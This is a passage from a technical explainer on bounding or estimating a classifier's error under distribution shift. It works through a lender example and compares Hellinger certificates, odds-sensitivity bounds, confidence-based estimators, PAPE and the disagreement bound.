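where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For the lender's four models D is 2, and 2,000 applications from each region would add 54 points at 95% confidence. The review classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and there were between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, so the term would be about 900%. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical limits. They used the theory for comparisons instead, and found that an approximate divergence correlated well with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another. Even this approximation would be unsafe in a certificate. Finding the best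 separating classifier is computationally intractable for linear models, and an imperfect one understates the divergence. The disagreement bound from Rosenfeld and Garg, part of the fourth view, refines the divergence by fixing one of the two models.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 papers with bounds of this type. None of the papers had computed its whole bound on data, and 22 of the bounds contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under covariate shift and overlap. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, building both tasks so that covariate shift and overlap held and no weight exceeded about 11. All four bounds were above 100%.

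Much of the excess came from the sampling terms. The bounds apply to the average error of randomly perturbed copies of a network, and they grow with the distance that training moves the network from a starting point fixed in advance. When the researchers used part of the training data to choose a better starting point, some bounds fell below 100%. The tightest bound still needed target labels, and the tightest one without them used importance weights that the researchers assumed were known exactly. The best label-free result therefore depends on the assumptions of the first view. A lender that tests a finished model on separate loans avoids the term that grows with training, but it still has to account for λ.

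### A limit over every population within a Hellinger distance

Distributionally robust certification drops λ by limiting the change in inputs and outcomes together. One chooses a set of populations around the source and calculates the highest risk that the model has on any of them. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, define the set by the Hellinger distance H, where

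H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √( P(z) Q(z) ),

and z runs over all combinations of inputs and outcome. The squared distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no cases in common. If ε is the source error rate and ρ² the largest squared distance allowed, the target error rate is at most

ε + 2(1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

as long as ρ² is no more than 1 − √ε.

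The formula has a geometric meaning. The square roots of a population's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and 1 − H² is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. If ε = sin²(a) and 1 − ρ² = cos(θ), the limit equals sin²(a + θ), so a shift of angle θ can raise the angle a by at most θ. No tighter limit on error rates is possible without further assumptions, because some population always reaches this one. That population multiplies the probability of every misclassified case by one factor and of every correctly classified case by another.

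The lender's error rate of 20% corresponds to an angle of 26.6°. The squared distance between the income mixes at home and in Region B is 1 − √(0.5 × 0.6) − √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.005, which corresponds to an angle of 5.8°. The two angles add up to 32.3° before rounding, so the limit is sin²(32.3°), or 28.6%. If label shift holds, the squared distance is 1 − √(0.2 × 0.52) − √(0.8 × 0.48), or about 0.058. The angle is then 19.6° and the limit is 52%, exactly the default rate that label shift implies.

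The limit rises with the source error, so the lender can allow for sampling error by using its home certificate of 22.7% instead of the 20% estimate.

| Largest squared distance allowed | Limit if home risk is exactly 20% | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (income mix only) | 28.6% | 31.7% |
| 0.01 | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.02 | 38.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.058 (label shift) | 52.0% | 55.3% |
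| 0.1 | 62.8% | 66.0% |

Besides the radius, the method requires a loss with a known maximum and labelled cases drawn independently from the source. It works with black-box models and does not require overlap. For other bounded losses, Weber and colleagues also prove a version that uses the mean and variance of the loss on the source.

They applied the method to EfficientNet-B7, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They report the first non-vacuous certificates for a problem of this size, with 99% confidence. "Non-vacuous" describes a curve of limits against the radius, because the general ImageNet certificates do not include an estimate of how far any particular new set of photographs lies from the original. For example, if a classifier errs on 16% of source images, the population formula gives an error limit of 50% at a squared distance of 0.069 and 100%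 at 0.6.

Other experiments compared the limits with actual errors under 100,000 random changes to the class mix of an image dataset and a dataset of written reviews. The errors stayed within the limits, but with a clear gap. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the limits also cover many shifts that are not label shifts.

The certificates were much tighter on digits whose colour predicted the class in training but had the opposite meaning in the test data. Suppose a classifier relies on colour alone and is always right on the training population and always wrong on the test population. If a share γ of a mixture comes from the training population, the classifier's error on that mixture is 1 − γ. The squared distance between the training population and the mixture is 1 − √γ, and the formula then gives a bound of 1 − γ, equal to the actual error.

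### Why the applications cannot set the radius

Weber and colleagues suggest that, under covariate shift, one could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs. The reason is that the sum in the definition of H² separates into an input part and an outcome part:

1 − H² = Σ_x √( P_S(x) P_T(x) ) · Σ_y √( P_S(y|x) P_T(y|x) ).

The inner sum is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the outcome probabilities for that input are the same in both populations. The distance between the inputs is therefore a lower limit on the full distance, and the two are equal only when covariate shift holds. A lender that sets its radius to 0.005 because it measured that distance between the applications has implicitly assumed covariate shift. Under that assumption Region B's default rate is 22%, so the 28.6% limit is looser than necessary. If covariate shift fails at all, the full distance is greater than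 0.005 and the radius is too small.

Adding fields to the form can only increase the measured distance, even if those fields have nothing to do with default. For bell curves of equal width whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, Weber and colleagues use the formula 1 − exp(−δ²/8) for the squared distance. With several independent fields, the values of δ² add up. If forty such fields each move by half a standard deviation, the squared distance is 0.71 and the lender's limit is 100%. The researchers also call estimating the distance between complicated inputs such as images "largely an open problem".

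For an error rate, then, the lender's choice of radius nearly determines the bound, whatever the applications look like. The calculation adds information only if the lender has a separate reason to believe the radius is large enough.

### Successors that cover fewer populations

Several papers from 2026 try to tighten such limits by changing which populations they cover. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers only populations close to both the source and a second reference population, or anchor, that represents the target. The worst-case risk under both conditions cannot be higher than under either one alone.

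The lender could use its records, reweighted to Region B's income mix, as the second anchor. The reweighted records have a default rate of 22%. If Region B lies within a squared distance of 0.01 from them, its default rate is at most 34.7%, even if the lender allows a distance of 0.058 from the original records. The second radius measures only the invisible change in default rates, because the reweighting already accounts for the visible change in incomes. The lender still has to choose this radius, and a choice of 0.01 rules out the label-shift version of Region B by assumption, since that version lies at 0.054 from the reweighted records.

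The same paper shows that cases absent from a reference population can make up at most 1 − (1 − ρ²)² of another population, in the units used here. A radius of ρ² = 0.005 allows up to 1% of Region B's cases to be of a kind missing from the lender's records, and ρ² = 0.058 allows about 11%.

Other work uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one population into another. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes covariate shift and limits the new risk to the source risk plus the distance times a sensitivity, which is the fastest rate at which risk can change as the inputs change. Suppose that moving one applicant between income bands counts as a distance of 1. Region B is then 0.1 away, because a tenth of the applicants have to move, and the sensitivity is 20 points, the difference in risk between bands. The limit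 is 20% + 0.1 × 20 points, or 22%, which is exactly region B's risk.

The Wasserstein limit is tighter than the Hellinger one because it assumes covariate shift and uses information about how the default rate varies with income. One can compute a network's sensitivity from its parameters, but must assume how quickly the outcome probabilities change between similar inputs. In Weber and colleagues' comparisons on simulated data, two older Wasserstein certificates grew looser as the networks became larger, while the Hellinger limit barely changed. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case risk within a given Wasserstein distance, and the difference between them shows how loose the upper limit could be.

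### Limiting the change in odds

A Hellinger radius limits the average change over the whole population, so a small group can still change a lot. With Region B's income mix and a squared distance of 0.058, the default rate among high-income applicants could rise from 10% to about 53% while the low-income rate stayed the same. A sensitivity parameter instead limits the change for each kind of applicant.

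Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a model of this type to certify the tail risk of loans whose outcomes earlier decisions have hidden. The parameter Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of an outcome may differ between observed and unobserved cases with the same inputs. Odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. If a share p of the observed cases default, the share among unobserved cases lies between

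p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

At Γ = 1 the two limits are equal and covariate shift holds.

The lender observes no outcomes in Region B, so it applies the formula to both bands. At Γ = 2, low-income applicants default at a rate between 17.6% and 46.2%, and high-income applicants at a rate between 5.3% and 18.2%. With 60% of applicants in the low band, the overall default rate is at least 0.6 × 17.6% + 0.4 × 5.3% = 12.7% and at most 0.6 × 46.2% + 0.4 × 18.2% = 35.0%.

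| Γ | Lowest default rate in Region B | Highest default rate in Region B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.5 | 16.1% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 43.8% |
| 4.33 | 6.4% | 52.0% |

Label shift multiplies the odds by about 4.3 in both bands, so the lender needs a Γ at least that large to cover it. The same method works for a model that rejects some applicants. For each kind of applicant, the lender assigns the highest permitted probability to the outcome that would make the model's prediction wrong.

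Every value in these ranges is consistent with the lender's data and the chosen Γ, so more home loans cannot narrow them. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper limit at Γ = 2 from 35.0% to 40.6%, using Hoeffding's inequality for each band's 1,000 loans with a 2.5% chance of failure in each. More loans would remove the extra 5.6 points but not the 13 points between 22% and 35%. Mansouri states that Γ has to come from outside the data, supported by knowledge of the field or by additional outcomes.

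### Justifying a radius or a value of Γ

Past shifts are the natural evidence for choosing the limit. A lender that has entered several regions can calculate afterwards how far each one differed from the records it had at the time. Suppose it sets the limit at the largest of k past shifts. If the new region is effectively another random draw from the same pool of regions, the chance that its shift exceeds that limit is at most 1/(k + 1). The lender would therefore need 19 earlier regions for 95% confidence, before allowing for errors in measuring their shifts. The argument also fails if the new region differs systematically from the others, and such a difference may be why the lender had not entered it before.

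The example lender can compare only its city and rural branches. Within each income band, both branches have the same default rates, which suggests Γ = 1 and a default rate of 22% in Region B. But the squared Hellinger distance between the branches is 0.084, almost entirely because their income mixes differ, and using that distance as the radius gives a limit of 58.9%. If the lender also compares home owners and renters separately, the odds differ by a factor of up to 2.7. The same data can therefore give very different limits, depending on the measure of shift and on which fields the lender holds fixed.

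Sometimes the radius can be derived from how the data arose. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) compares outcomes among people who received a treatment with the outcomes that would occur if everyone received it. If a share e of people with the same inputs received the treatment, the squared Hellinger distance between the two outcome distributions is at most 1 − √e. A lender that approved 80% of applicants with the same inputs could therefore use 0.106 as the bound on the squared distance between approved applicants and all applicants with those inputs. The bound requires the observed group to be a known share of the whole population. None of the lender's records come from Region B, so the result gives no radius there.

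Converting such knowledge into a distance can also give a looser bound than using it directly. Suppose 80% of applicants are approved and 20% of those borrowers default. The Hellinger bound on the default rate among all applicants is then 64%. Assuming that every rejected applicant would default gives a bound of 0.8 × 20% + 20% = 36%.

The lender can work out which value would change its decision instead of defending one value. Suppose it loses money in Region B if more than 30% of loans default. The upper limit reaches 30% at a Γ of about 1.56, so entering Region B is safe on this measure only if the odds of default there are at most 56% higher than for similar applicants at home. Credit officers can discuss that number more easily than a Hellinger distance. The corresponding squared distance is 0.0067, of which the difference in income mix accounts for 0.005.

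### The cost of covering an unseen future regime

Past shifts say little about a kind of event that the records do not contain. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies an environment that switches between a calm and a crisis regime. Let π be the share of crisis cases in the training data and p the probability that the next period is a crisis. The expected risk in the next period then differs from the risk on the training mixture by exactly

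(p − π)(R_crisis − R_calm).

Suppose all of the lender's records come from calm years, and the chance of a crisis is 10%. Region B's default rate would be 22% in a calm year and 50% in a crisis, so its expected default rate is 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 50%, or 24.8%. If the lender does not know how borrowers behave in a crisis, it has to allow for all of them defaulting, so its upper limit on the expected rate is 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 100%, or 29.8%. If it also cannot bound the chance of a crisis, no upper limit below 100% is valid.

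Poudel proves that more calm data do not help. The proof uses two possible worlds that are identical in calm periods but differ in a crisis. Any model learned from calm data alone does worse than the best possible model in at least one of these worlds, by an amount proportional to p and to how different the crisis inputs look. A related result is that a certificate valid for every plausible chance of a crisis must allow for a mismatch between p and π, even if the mismatch is zero.

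Poudel tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, with models that predicted whether the next day's price would rise or fall. Each of the 84 windows used eight years for training and the following two for testing. When Poudel calculated the allowance using the actual share of crisis days in the test period, its rank correlation with the change in error was 0.73. Using a forecast of that share made from the training data alone, the correlation was 0.08, and its confidence interval included zero.

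The first figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same change in the share of crisis days contributes to both the allowance and the measured change in error. The second figure is more informative. A classifier could separate calm from crisis days almost perfectly, but the training data did not show how common crises would be in the next two years.

These limits also apply to the average over calm and crisis years, but the lender experiences only one kind of year at a time. In the example, the 29.8% limit on the expected default rate can be correct even if half of the lender's borrowers default in a crisis year.

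## Fourth view: infer accuracy from the model's own predictions

On the third view, the certificate depended on a limit that the lender had to choose with little evidence. On the fourth view, the lender should look instead at its model's predictions on the new applications. Most classifiers output a probability with each prediction, and it tends to be lower when the prediction is wrong. If that pattern holds in the new region, a drop in these probabilities indicates a rise in errors. The identifiability result allows this, because the risk of a particular model can be known even when the outcome probabilities are not.

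A model is *calibrated* on a population if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies in that population. For example, 30% of applicants with a predicted default probability of 30% do default. Suppose again that the lender's model gives low-income applicants a default probability of 30% and high-income applicants 10%, and that it is calibrated on its original population. It predicts repayment for everyone, with a *confidence* of 70% for low-income applicants and 90% for high-income applicants.

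### Confidence, thresholds and agreement

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target population. In Region B this is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%, which implies an error rate of 22%. The estimate is right only if average confidence equals accuracy in that population, but neural networks are often overconfident even on the population they were trained on.

Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction in 2021, the *difference of confidences*. It starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, write it as

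estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

This removes any overconfidence that is the same in both populations. If the lender's model halved its default probabilities to 15% and 5%, its average confidence would be 90% at home and 86% in Region C, where 90% of applicants have low incomes. For Region C, average confidence alone would imply an error rate of 14%, and the difference of confidences would give 24%, but the true rate under covariate shift is 28%. The correction is too small because the model is overconfident by 15 points in the low band and only 5 points in the high band, so its overconfidence grows with the share of low-income applicants.

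Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence*, which uses the ranking of the confidences instead of their values:

1. Score each labelled source case by the model's confidence, or by another measure of certainty such as negative entropy.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of source cases scoring below t equals the source error rate.
3. Report the share of target cases scoring below t as the estimated target error rate.

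The lender needs a threshold with 20% of home applicants below it. The low-income half of those applicants all have a confidence of 70%, so the lender must break ties at random, counting 40% of them as below. The estimated error rate is then 40% of the low-income share, or 24% in Region B and 36% in Region C. In a region where only 20% of applicants had low incomes, the method would estimate 8% when the true rate was 14%. It can therefore err in either direction even when covariate shift holds and the model is perfectly calibrated. The method implicitly assumes that the threshold that matches the error rate at home also matches it in the target. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the target has its own correct threshold, but found that the source threshold worked remarkably well for deep networks. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

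Another approach trains several models independently and uses the rate at which they disagree to estimate their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan, Baek and Kolter gave the theoretical reason in 2022. Suppose that a share p of the models predict default for an applicant, and that such applicants default with probability p. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Two randomly chosen models disagree with the same probability, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. As Garg and colleagues point out, this requires calibration on the target, which here means that the share of models predicting default must match the actual default rate among such applicants. Disagreement also cannot reveal mistakes that all the models make. If the lender trained more models on home loans, nearly all of them would predict repayment for everyone, because both default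 rates are well below one half. The models would almost never disagree, and the estimated error rate would be about 0%, even on home loans.

| Method | Estimate, Region B | Estimate, Region C | What must hold in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 22% | 28% | Average confidence equals accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | 22% | 28% | Overconfidence is the same as at home |
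| Thresholded confidence | 24% | 36% | The home threshold still matches the error rate |
| Agreement | 0% | 0% | The share of models voting for an outcome equals its probability |

If label shift holds in Region B, the true error rate is 52%, but every estimate in the table stays the same because the applications are unchanged.

The reliability of these estimates also varies in benchmarks. Deng and colleagues measured how closely twelve label-free scores tracked true accuracy over many image datasets. Thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences did well on standard and artificially corrupted photographs, but less well for some network types on bird species and on images with 3D-aware changes. Scores that also measured how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes generally did better, though Deng and colleagues add that these may be less reliable when some classes are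 much rarer than others, as defaults usually are. Even when a score correlates highly with accuracy, converting it into an error rate requires some labelled target populations to fit the relationship.

### PAPE: recalibrating for the new population

Calibration at home does not guarantee calibration elsewhere, even under covariate shift. Suppose a cruder model gives every applicant a default probability of 20%. It is calibrated at home, where 20% of applicants default, but not in Region C, where 28% do. Each band has the same default rate in both places, but the model gives both bands the same score, and Region C has a different mix of them.

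Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, address this with a method called PAPE, short for Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation. It first estimates importance weights with a classifier that separates source from target inputs. It then uses the weighted source cases to fit a function c that converts the model's score into an outcome probability. Finally, it averages the expected loss over the target inputs:

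R̂_T = E_T[ c(f(X)) · ℓ(f(X), 1) + (1 − c(f(X))) · ℓ(f(X), 0) ],

where f(X) stands for the score in c and for the resulting prediction in ℓ. With Region C's weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the cruder model's score of 20% becomes 28%, so the estimated risk is 28% too. The recalibration affects only the estimate, and the model's own predictions do not change.

The error of this estimate has a simple bound. For each score v, let α_v be the difference between the true outcome rate in the target and c(v). The *calibration error* α is the average size of α_v over the target population. Getting the probability wrong by α_v changes the expected loss at that score by α_v times the difference between the losses for the two outcomes. If losses lie between 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1, so

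| R_T − R̂_T | ≤ α.

In Region B under label shift, PAPE would use 30% and 10% when the true rates are 65% and 32.5%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 22.5 = 30 points, which equals the gap between the estimate of 22% and the true 52%. But nobody can measure α without target outcomes, so the bound does not give the lender a certificate.

Białek and colleagues also bound the calibration error when the weights are imperfect. Their bound applies to a model that is calibrated on the source under every weighting in some class. Under covariate shift, the model's calibration error in the target is at most the calibration error left on the source plus the average absolute error of the best weighting in the class. This bound again depends on the true weights.

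They argue that PAPE should usually be more precise than ordinary importance weighting, because it averages probabilities instead of 0-or-1 outcomes. They prove this when source and target are identical and the model is calibrated, but the proof treats the calibration function as known, when in practice it is estimated from the same labelled cases. For the lender's two-score model, the fitted probabilities are just each band's recorded default rate. PAPE then gives the same estimate as importance weighting, with the same sampling error from the 2,000 loans, so any advantage must come from smoothing over many distinct scores.

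The main test used US census data from 2015 to 2018, with five prediction tasks, five kinds of model and all fifty states. After removing small or badly predicted datasets, the researchers had 959 combinations of task, model and state. They split the later data for these into 36,557 batches of 2,000 people and measured how far off each method was on average, in standard errors. One standard error is how much the result typically varies by chance between samples of that size, or about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. A second test used eight datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets with deliberately chosen shifts that need not be covariate shifts.

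| Method | Accuracy, census | F1, census | Accuracy, TableShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the earlier test result | 1.62 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 | 1.94 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 | 1.74 |
| Calibrated confidence without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.79 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

PAPE was the most accurate throughout, but its lead over importance weighting was small. Random variation limits how accurate any method could be. Even if performance had been completely stable, repeating the earlier test result would have missed by about 0.8 standard errors on average. Repeating the old result was good enough when accuracy had changed by less than two standard errors. PAPE's advantage was largest when performance had changed a lot. These averages count overestimates and underestimates of performance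 equally, so they do not show how often a lender relying on PAPE would underestimate its risk. Some of the researchers work at NannyML, which sells model monitoring.

Białek and colleagues state that PAPE requires covariate shift and overlap, and that it needs more labelled data as the number of inputs grows.

### The disagreement bound

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for an upper limit on the model's error instead of a best guess. They look for an alternative set of labels under which the model would do badly on the target, and then assume that it does no worse under the true labels.

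Let dis_T(f, g) be the share of target cases on which f and g give different answers, and dis_S(f, g) the share of source cases. The *disagreement discrepancy* between them is

Δ(f, g) = dis_T(f, g) − dis_S(f, g).

An error is a disagreement with the true label. If y* is the rule that assigns the true labels, then

R_T(f) = R_S(f) + Δ(f, y*).

This identity holds for every model and needs no assumptions, but the last term involves target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a second classifier h, the *critic*, trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels:

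Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, h).

Suppose the lender allows only the four critics whose predictions depend on income band alone. Its model predicts repayment for everyone, so the best critic for Region B predicts default for every low-income applicant. This critic disagrees with the model on 60% of applicants in Region B and 50% at home, a discrepancy of 10 points. Adding the discrepancy to the home error rate of 20% limits the model's error rate in Region B to 30%, apart from sampling error. For Region C, the discrepancy is 90% − 50% = 40 points, and the limit is 60%.

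The third view's divergence bound gave 72% for Region B under covariate shift. The disagreement bound is tighter because it fixes one of the two models being compared and replaces the unknown error of the best joint model with the assumption about the critic.

The theorem adds an allowance for sampling error. Under the assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

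where hats mark values measured on n_S source and n_T target cases that were not used to train the critic. The proof has three steps:

1. By the identity and the assumption, R_T(f) is at most R_S(f) − dis_S(f, h) + dis_T(f, h). All three terms can be estimated without target labels.
2. Each source case contributes 1 if the model is wrong, minus 1 if the model and the critic disagree. The result is 1, 0 or −1, a range of width 2. Each target case contributes 0 or 1.
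3. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the true value exceeds the measured one by more than t to exp( −2t² / (4/n_S + 1/n_T) ). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the last term of the theorem.

With 2,000 cases from each population and 99% confidence, this term alone adds 7.6 percentage points, so the lender's limit for Region B is 37.6%. At 95% confidence, which the lender used for its earlier certificates, the limit would be 36.1%. Training the critic requires applications but no outcomes, so a lender with spare home applications can keep all 2,000 loans for the measurement.

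The limit also depends on how well the critic is trained, because a poor critic finds too small a discrepancy. With two classes, the critic disagrees by predicting the other class, but with more classes, Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier training objectives could appear to succeed while the critic still agreed with the model. They designed a convex loss that lowers the critic's score for the model's predicted class relative to the average score of the other classes. On held-out data, it produced an average discrepancy of 0.332, compared with 0.322 and 0.169 for two earlier objectives. No one can guarantee finding the best critic, so the assumption applies to the critic that training finds.

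### When can the true labels be worse than the critic?

Under covariate shift, the assumption is always true for the best critic if the critic can be any rule based on the inputs. The error rate rises only because some inputs have become more common, and a critic that disagrees with the model on exactly those inputs has a discrepancy at least as large as the rise. But the form has forty fields and hardly any two applications have the same answers, so such a critic could disagree with the model on every new application and on none of the old ones. The limit would then be at least 100%.

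Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only simple critics, which are linear functions of the features a neural network has already learned, or of its *logits*, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities. They reason that if every simple rule that roughly fits the source labels implies a low target error, a low error is more plausible than a very complicated true rule. They also cite evidence that a linear function of such features can often classify well on a new population.

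This is a judgement about what kinds of shift occur, and we cannot confirm it from the data in advance. In the impossibility example, where source applicants had odd-numbered incomes and target applicants even-numbered ones, any critic with a single income cut-off has a discrepancy close to zero, even though the model's error could rise from 0% to 100%.

Label shift breaks the assumption in a more ordinary way. In Region B it raises the lender's error rate by 32 points, but no critic based on income exceeds 10 points. *ODD* (2025) derives a more general bound that represents this gap with an extra term, λ. If the same labelling rule applies in both populations, λ is zero and the bound reduces to the original one. Otherwise, λ depends on target labels. For Region B under label shift, it would have to be at least 52% − 30% = 22 points. *ODD* also develops a version of the method that accounts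 for where source and target inputs overlap.

### Results on eleven vision benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets whose shifts included new hospitals, later satellite photographs, different subtypes of the same object, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained networks by several methods and compared the bound with existing estimators. In the table, the mean absolute error is the average distance between the claimed and true error rates, and a claim is valid if the true error rate is no higher than the claimed rate. The results cover networks whose features were not trained adversarially.

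| Method | Mean absolute error | Validity rate | Average shortfall when the claim was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 0.118 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 16.7% | 0.122 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.001 |
| Disagreement bound, full features | 0.281 | 100% | none |
| Disagreement bound, logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.072 |

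Thresholded confidence gave the closest estimates on average, but it understated the error in 70% of cases. The logit version of the bound was valid in 98.9% of cases but was off by 15 points on average. Critics that use the full features can represent more rules, so their bounds were always valid but much looser.

The 98.9% is less conclusive than it looks. All the validity rates in the table are consistent with 90 tests, in which case 98.9% means one failure. Even if the tests were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, and these tests share datasets and networks. The sampling term also accounts for part of the validity. Without it, the claim was too low about a quarter of the time. The term adds at least 18 points for 68 cases, the size of the smallest test set, and shrinks as samples grow.

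An estimator can also gain validity from a safety margin. Rosenfeld and Garg added a constant to each estimate, choosing it on all but one of the datasets and testing it on the one left out. With a margin aimed at 95% validity, thresholded confidence reached 94.4%, with the same mean absolute error as the disagreement bound (0.150). But when it failed, its estimate was too low by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the disagreement bound. The margin also requires labelled results from many earlier shifts, which the critic does not.

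Once target labels are available, researchers can check the assumption. If the true error is far enough below the claimed limit, the assumption almost certainly held. Among shifts with at least 500 target cases, this check confirmed the assumption for 55.7% with full features but only 25.7% with logits. It was inconclusive for the rest. The logit version, which gives useful limits, therefore has less direct confirmation than the looser full-feature version.

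### Why adversarial training hides the shift

Domain-adversarial training, a common way of preparing a network for a new population, adjusts the features until a second network cannot distinguish source inputs from target inputs. This directly limits what a critic can find. On features trained this way, the logit version's validity rate fell to 75%.

To see why, turn any critic into a detector of target cases that answers "target" whenever the critic and the model disagree. On an even mix of source and target cases, its accuracy is

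½ · dis_T(f, h) + ½ · (1 − dis_S(f, h)) = ( 1 + Δ(f, h) ) / 2.

If training makes every such detector at most 52% accurate, no critic's discrepancy can exceed 4 percentage points, so the claimed limit stays close to the source error even if the model fails on the target.

For example, suppose the lender has outcomes only from its rural branch, where 16% default, and wants a limit for its city branch, where 24% do. As in the second view, matching the distributions of features removes income and keeps home ownership. Any critic that uses only ownership has a discrepancy of zero, so the limit before the sampling term is 16%, 8 points too low. A critic that could use income would have a discrepancy of 40 points, and the limit would be 56%.

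Rosenfeld and Garg identified this failure from the form of the assumption, which is an advantage over estimators whose conditions are unclear. The full-feature version remained valid in every adversarial case. When the logit version failed there, it was too low by 5.3 points on average. Thresholded confidence was valid in only 18.3% of cases, and when it failed it was too low by 10.0 points on average.

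### Tools for deployment decisions

*Suitability Filter* (2025) builds these ideas into a tool for testing whether a classifier is less accurate on a user's unlabelled data than on the provider's labelled test data. This is closer to what a user needs than a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the inputs change, since many such changes are harmless. But the applications from Region B are the same whether the default rate is 22% or 52%, so a useful guarantee against wrongly approving the classifier still needs an assumption that rules out one of those rates.

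Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, consider what happens when a developer replaces a model with one trained on shifted data. The lender might retrain on loans from Region C once it has outcomes there, and then use the new model at home as well. TRACE bounds the resulting change in risk on the *source* population, under covariate shift, by adding up

- the gap between each model's training and true risk;
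- the average distance between the two models' outputs;
- a penalty for the shift, equal to the distance between the inputs times the sensitivity of the loss to them;
- allowances for sampling error.

The breakdown uses labelled data from both populations and gives no limit on the risk in an unlabelled region. Anjidani and colleagues note that the overall change is easy to measure, and the breakdown is meant to explain it.

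The guarantee is also weaker than it appears. It requires the estimated sensitivity to be at least as large as the true sensitivity, which is the steepest rate of change anywhere. The estimate is a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the rates measured at individual cases, so it cannot exceed the steepest rate and meets the condition only if it happens to equal that rate. The paper describes these estimates as proxies and reports that a simplified score based on the model change and the shift correlates strongly with the actual change in risk.

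*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a method that estimates sensitivity, precision and other measures as well as accuracy. Its main idea is to calibrate each class separately. Networks trained on unbalanced data often mistake rare cases for common ones but seldom the reverse, so their predictions of the common class are overconfident and those of the rare class underconfident. Suppose a lending model flags 10% of applicants as likely defaulters, and its predictions are correct for 96% of flagged applicants and 86% of the rest. A single correction that assigns 87% confidence to every prediction matches the overall accuracy but is wrong for both groups. If the model flagged 30% of applicants in a new region, the single correction would still give 87%, while separate corrections would give 0.3 × 96% + 0.7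 × 86% = 89%. The 89% estimate is right only if the model's accuracy within each group stays the same.

MOVAL also combines several confidence scores and extends to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. In tests on six tasks and 6,572 settings, Li and colleagues report that it reduced estimation error relative to earlier methods by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation. The tests focused on changes in how images were acquired, such as a different scanner. MOVAL produces estimates, not certificates, so a hospital using them to approve a model would have to add its own safety margin.

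## The case for labelled audits: what can be checked without them

On the fifth view, the lender should lend to a random sample of applicants in Region B and count the defaults. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object to assuming covariate shift or label shift because nobody can verify these assumptions and real changes often break both. In an epidemic, for example, symptoms may change along with the number of sick people, because the virus mutates or a vaccine is only partly effective. They also argue that an alarm should go off when the model's risk has risen, not whenever the population has changed.

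Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar point about calibration. For any procedure that uses only old outcomes and new applications, there is a possible target population in which the procedure's probabilities are wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average. They conclude that users need either evidence from the target population or an assumption they can defend. Applications alone can refute some assumptions.

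### Which assumptions can applications refute?

The lender can check overlap by counting. If its 2,000 records are random draws and include no applicants of a certain type, that type makes up less than 0.15% of the source population, with 95% confidence. If the same type makes up 90% of a new region, its importance weight is at least 600, and no reweighting certificate will be useful.

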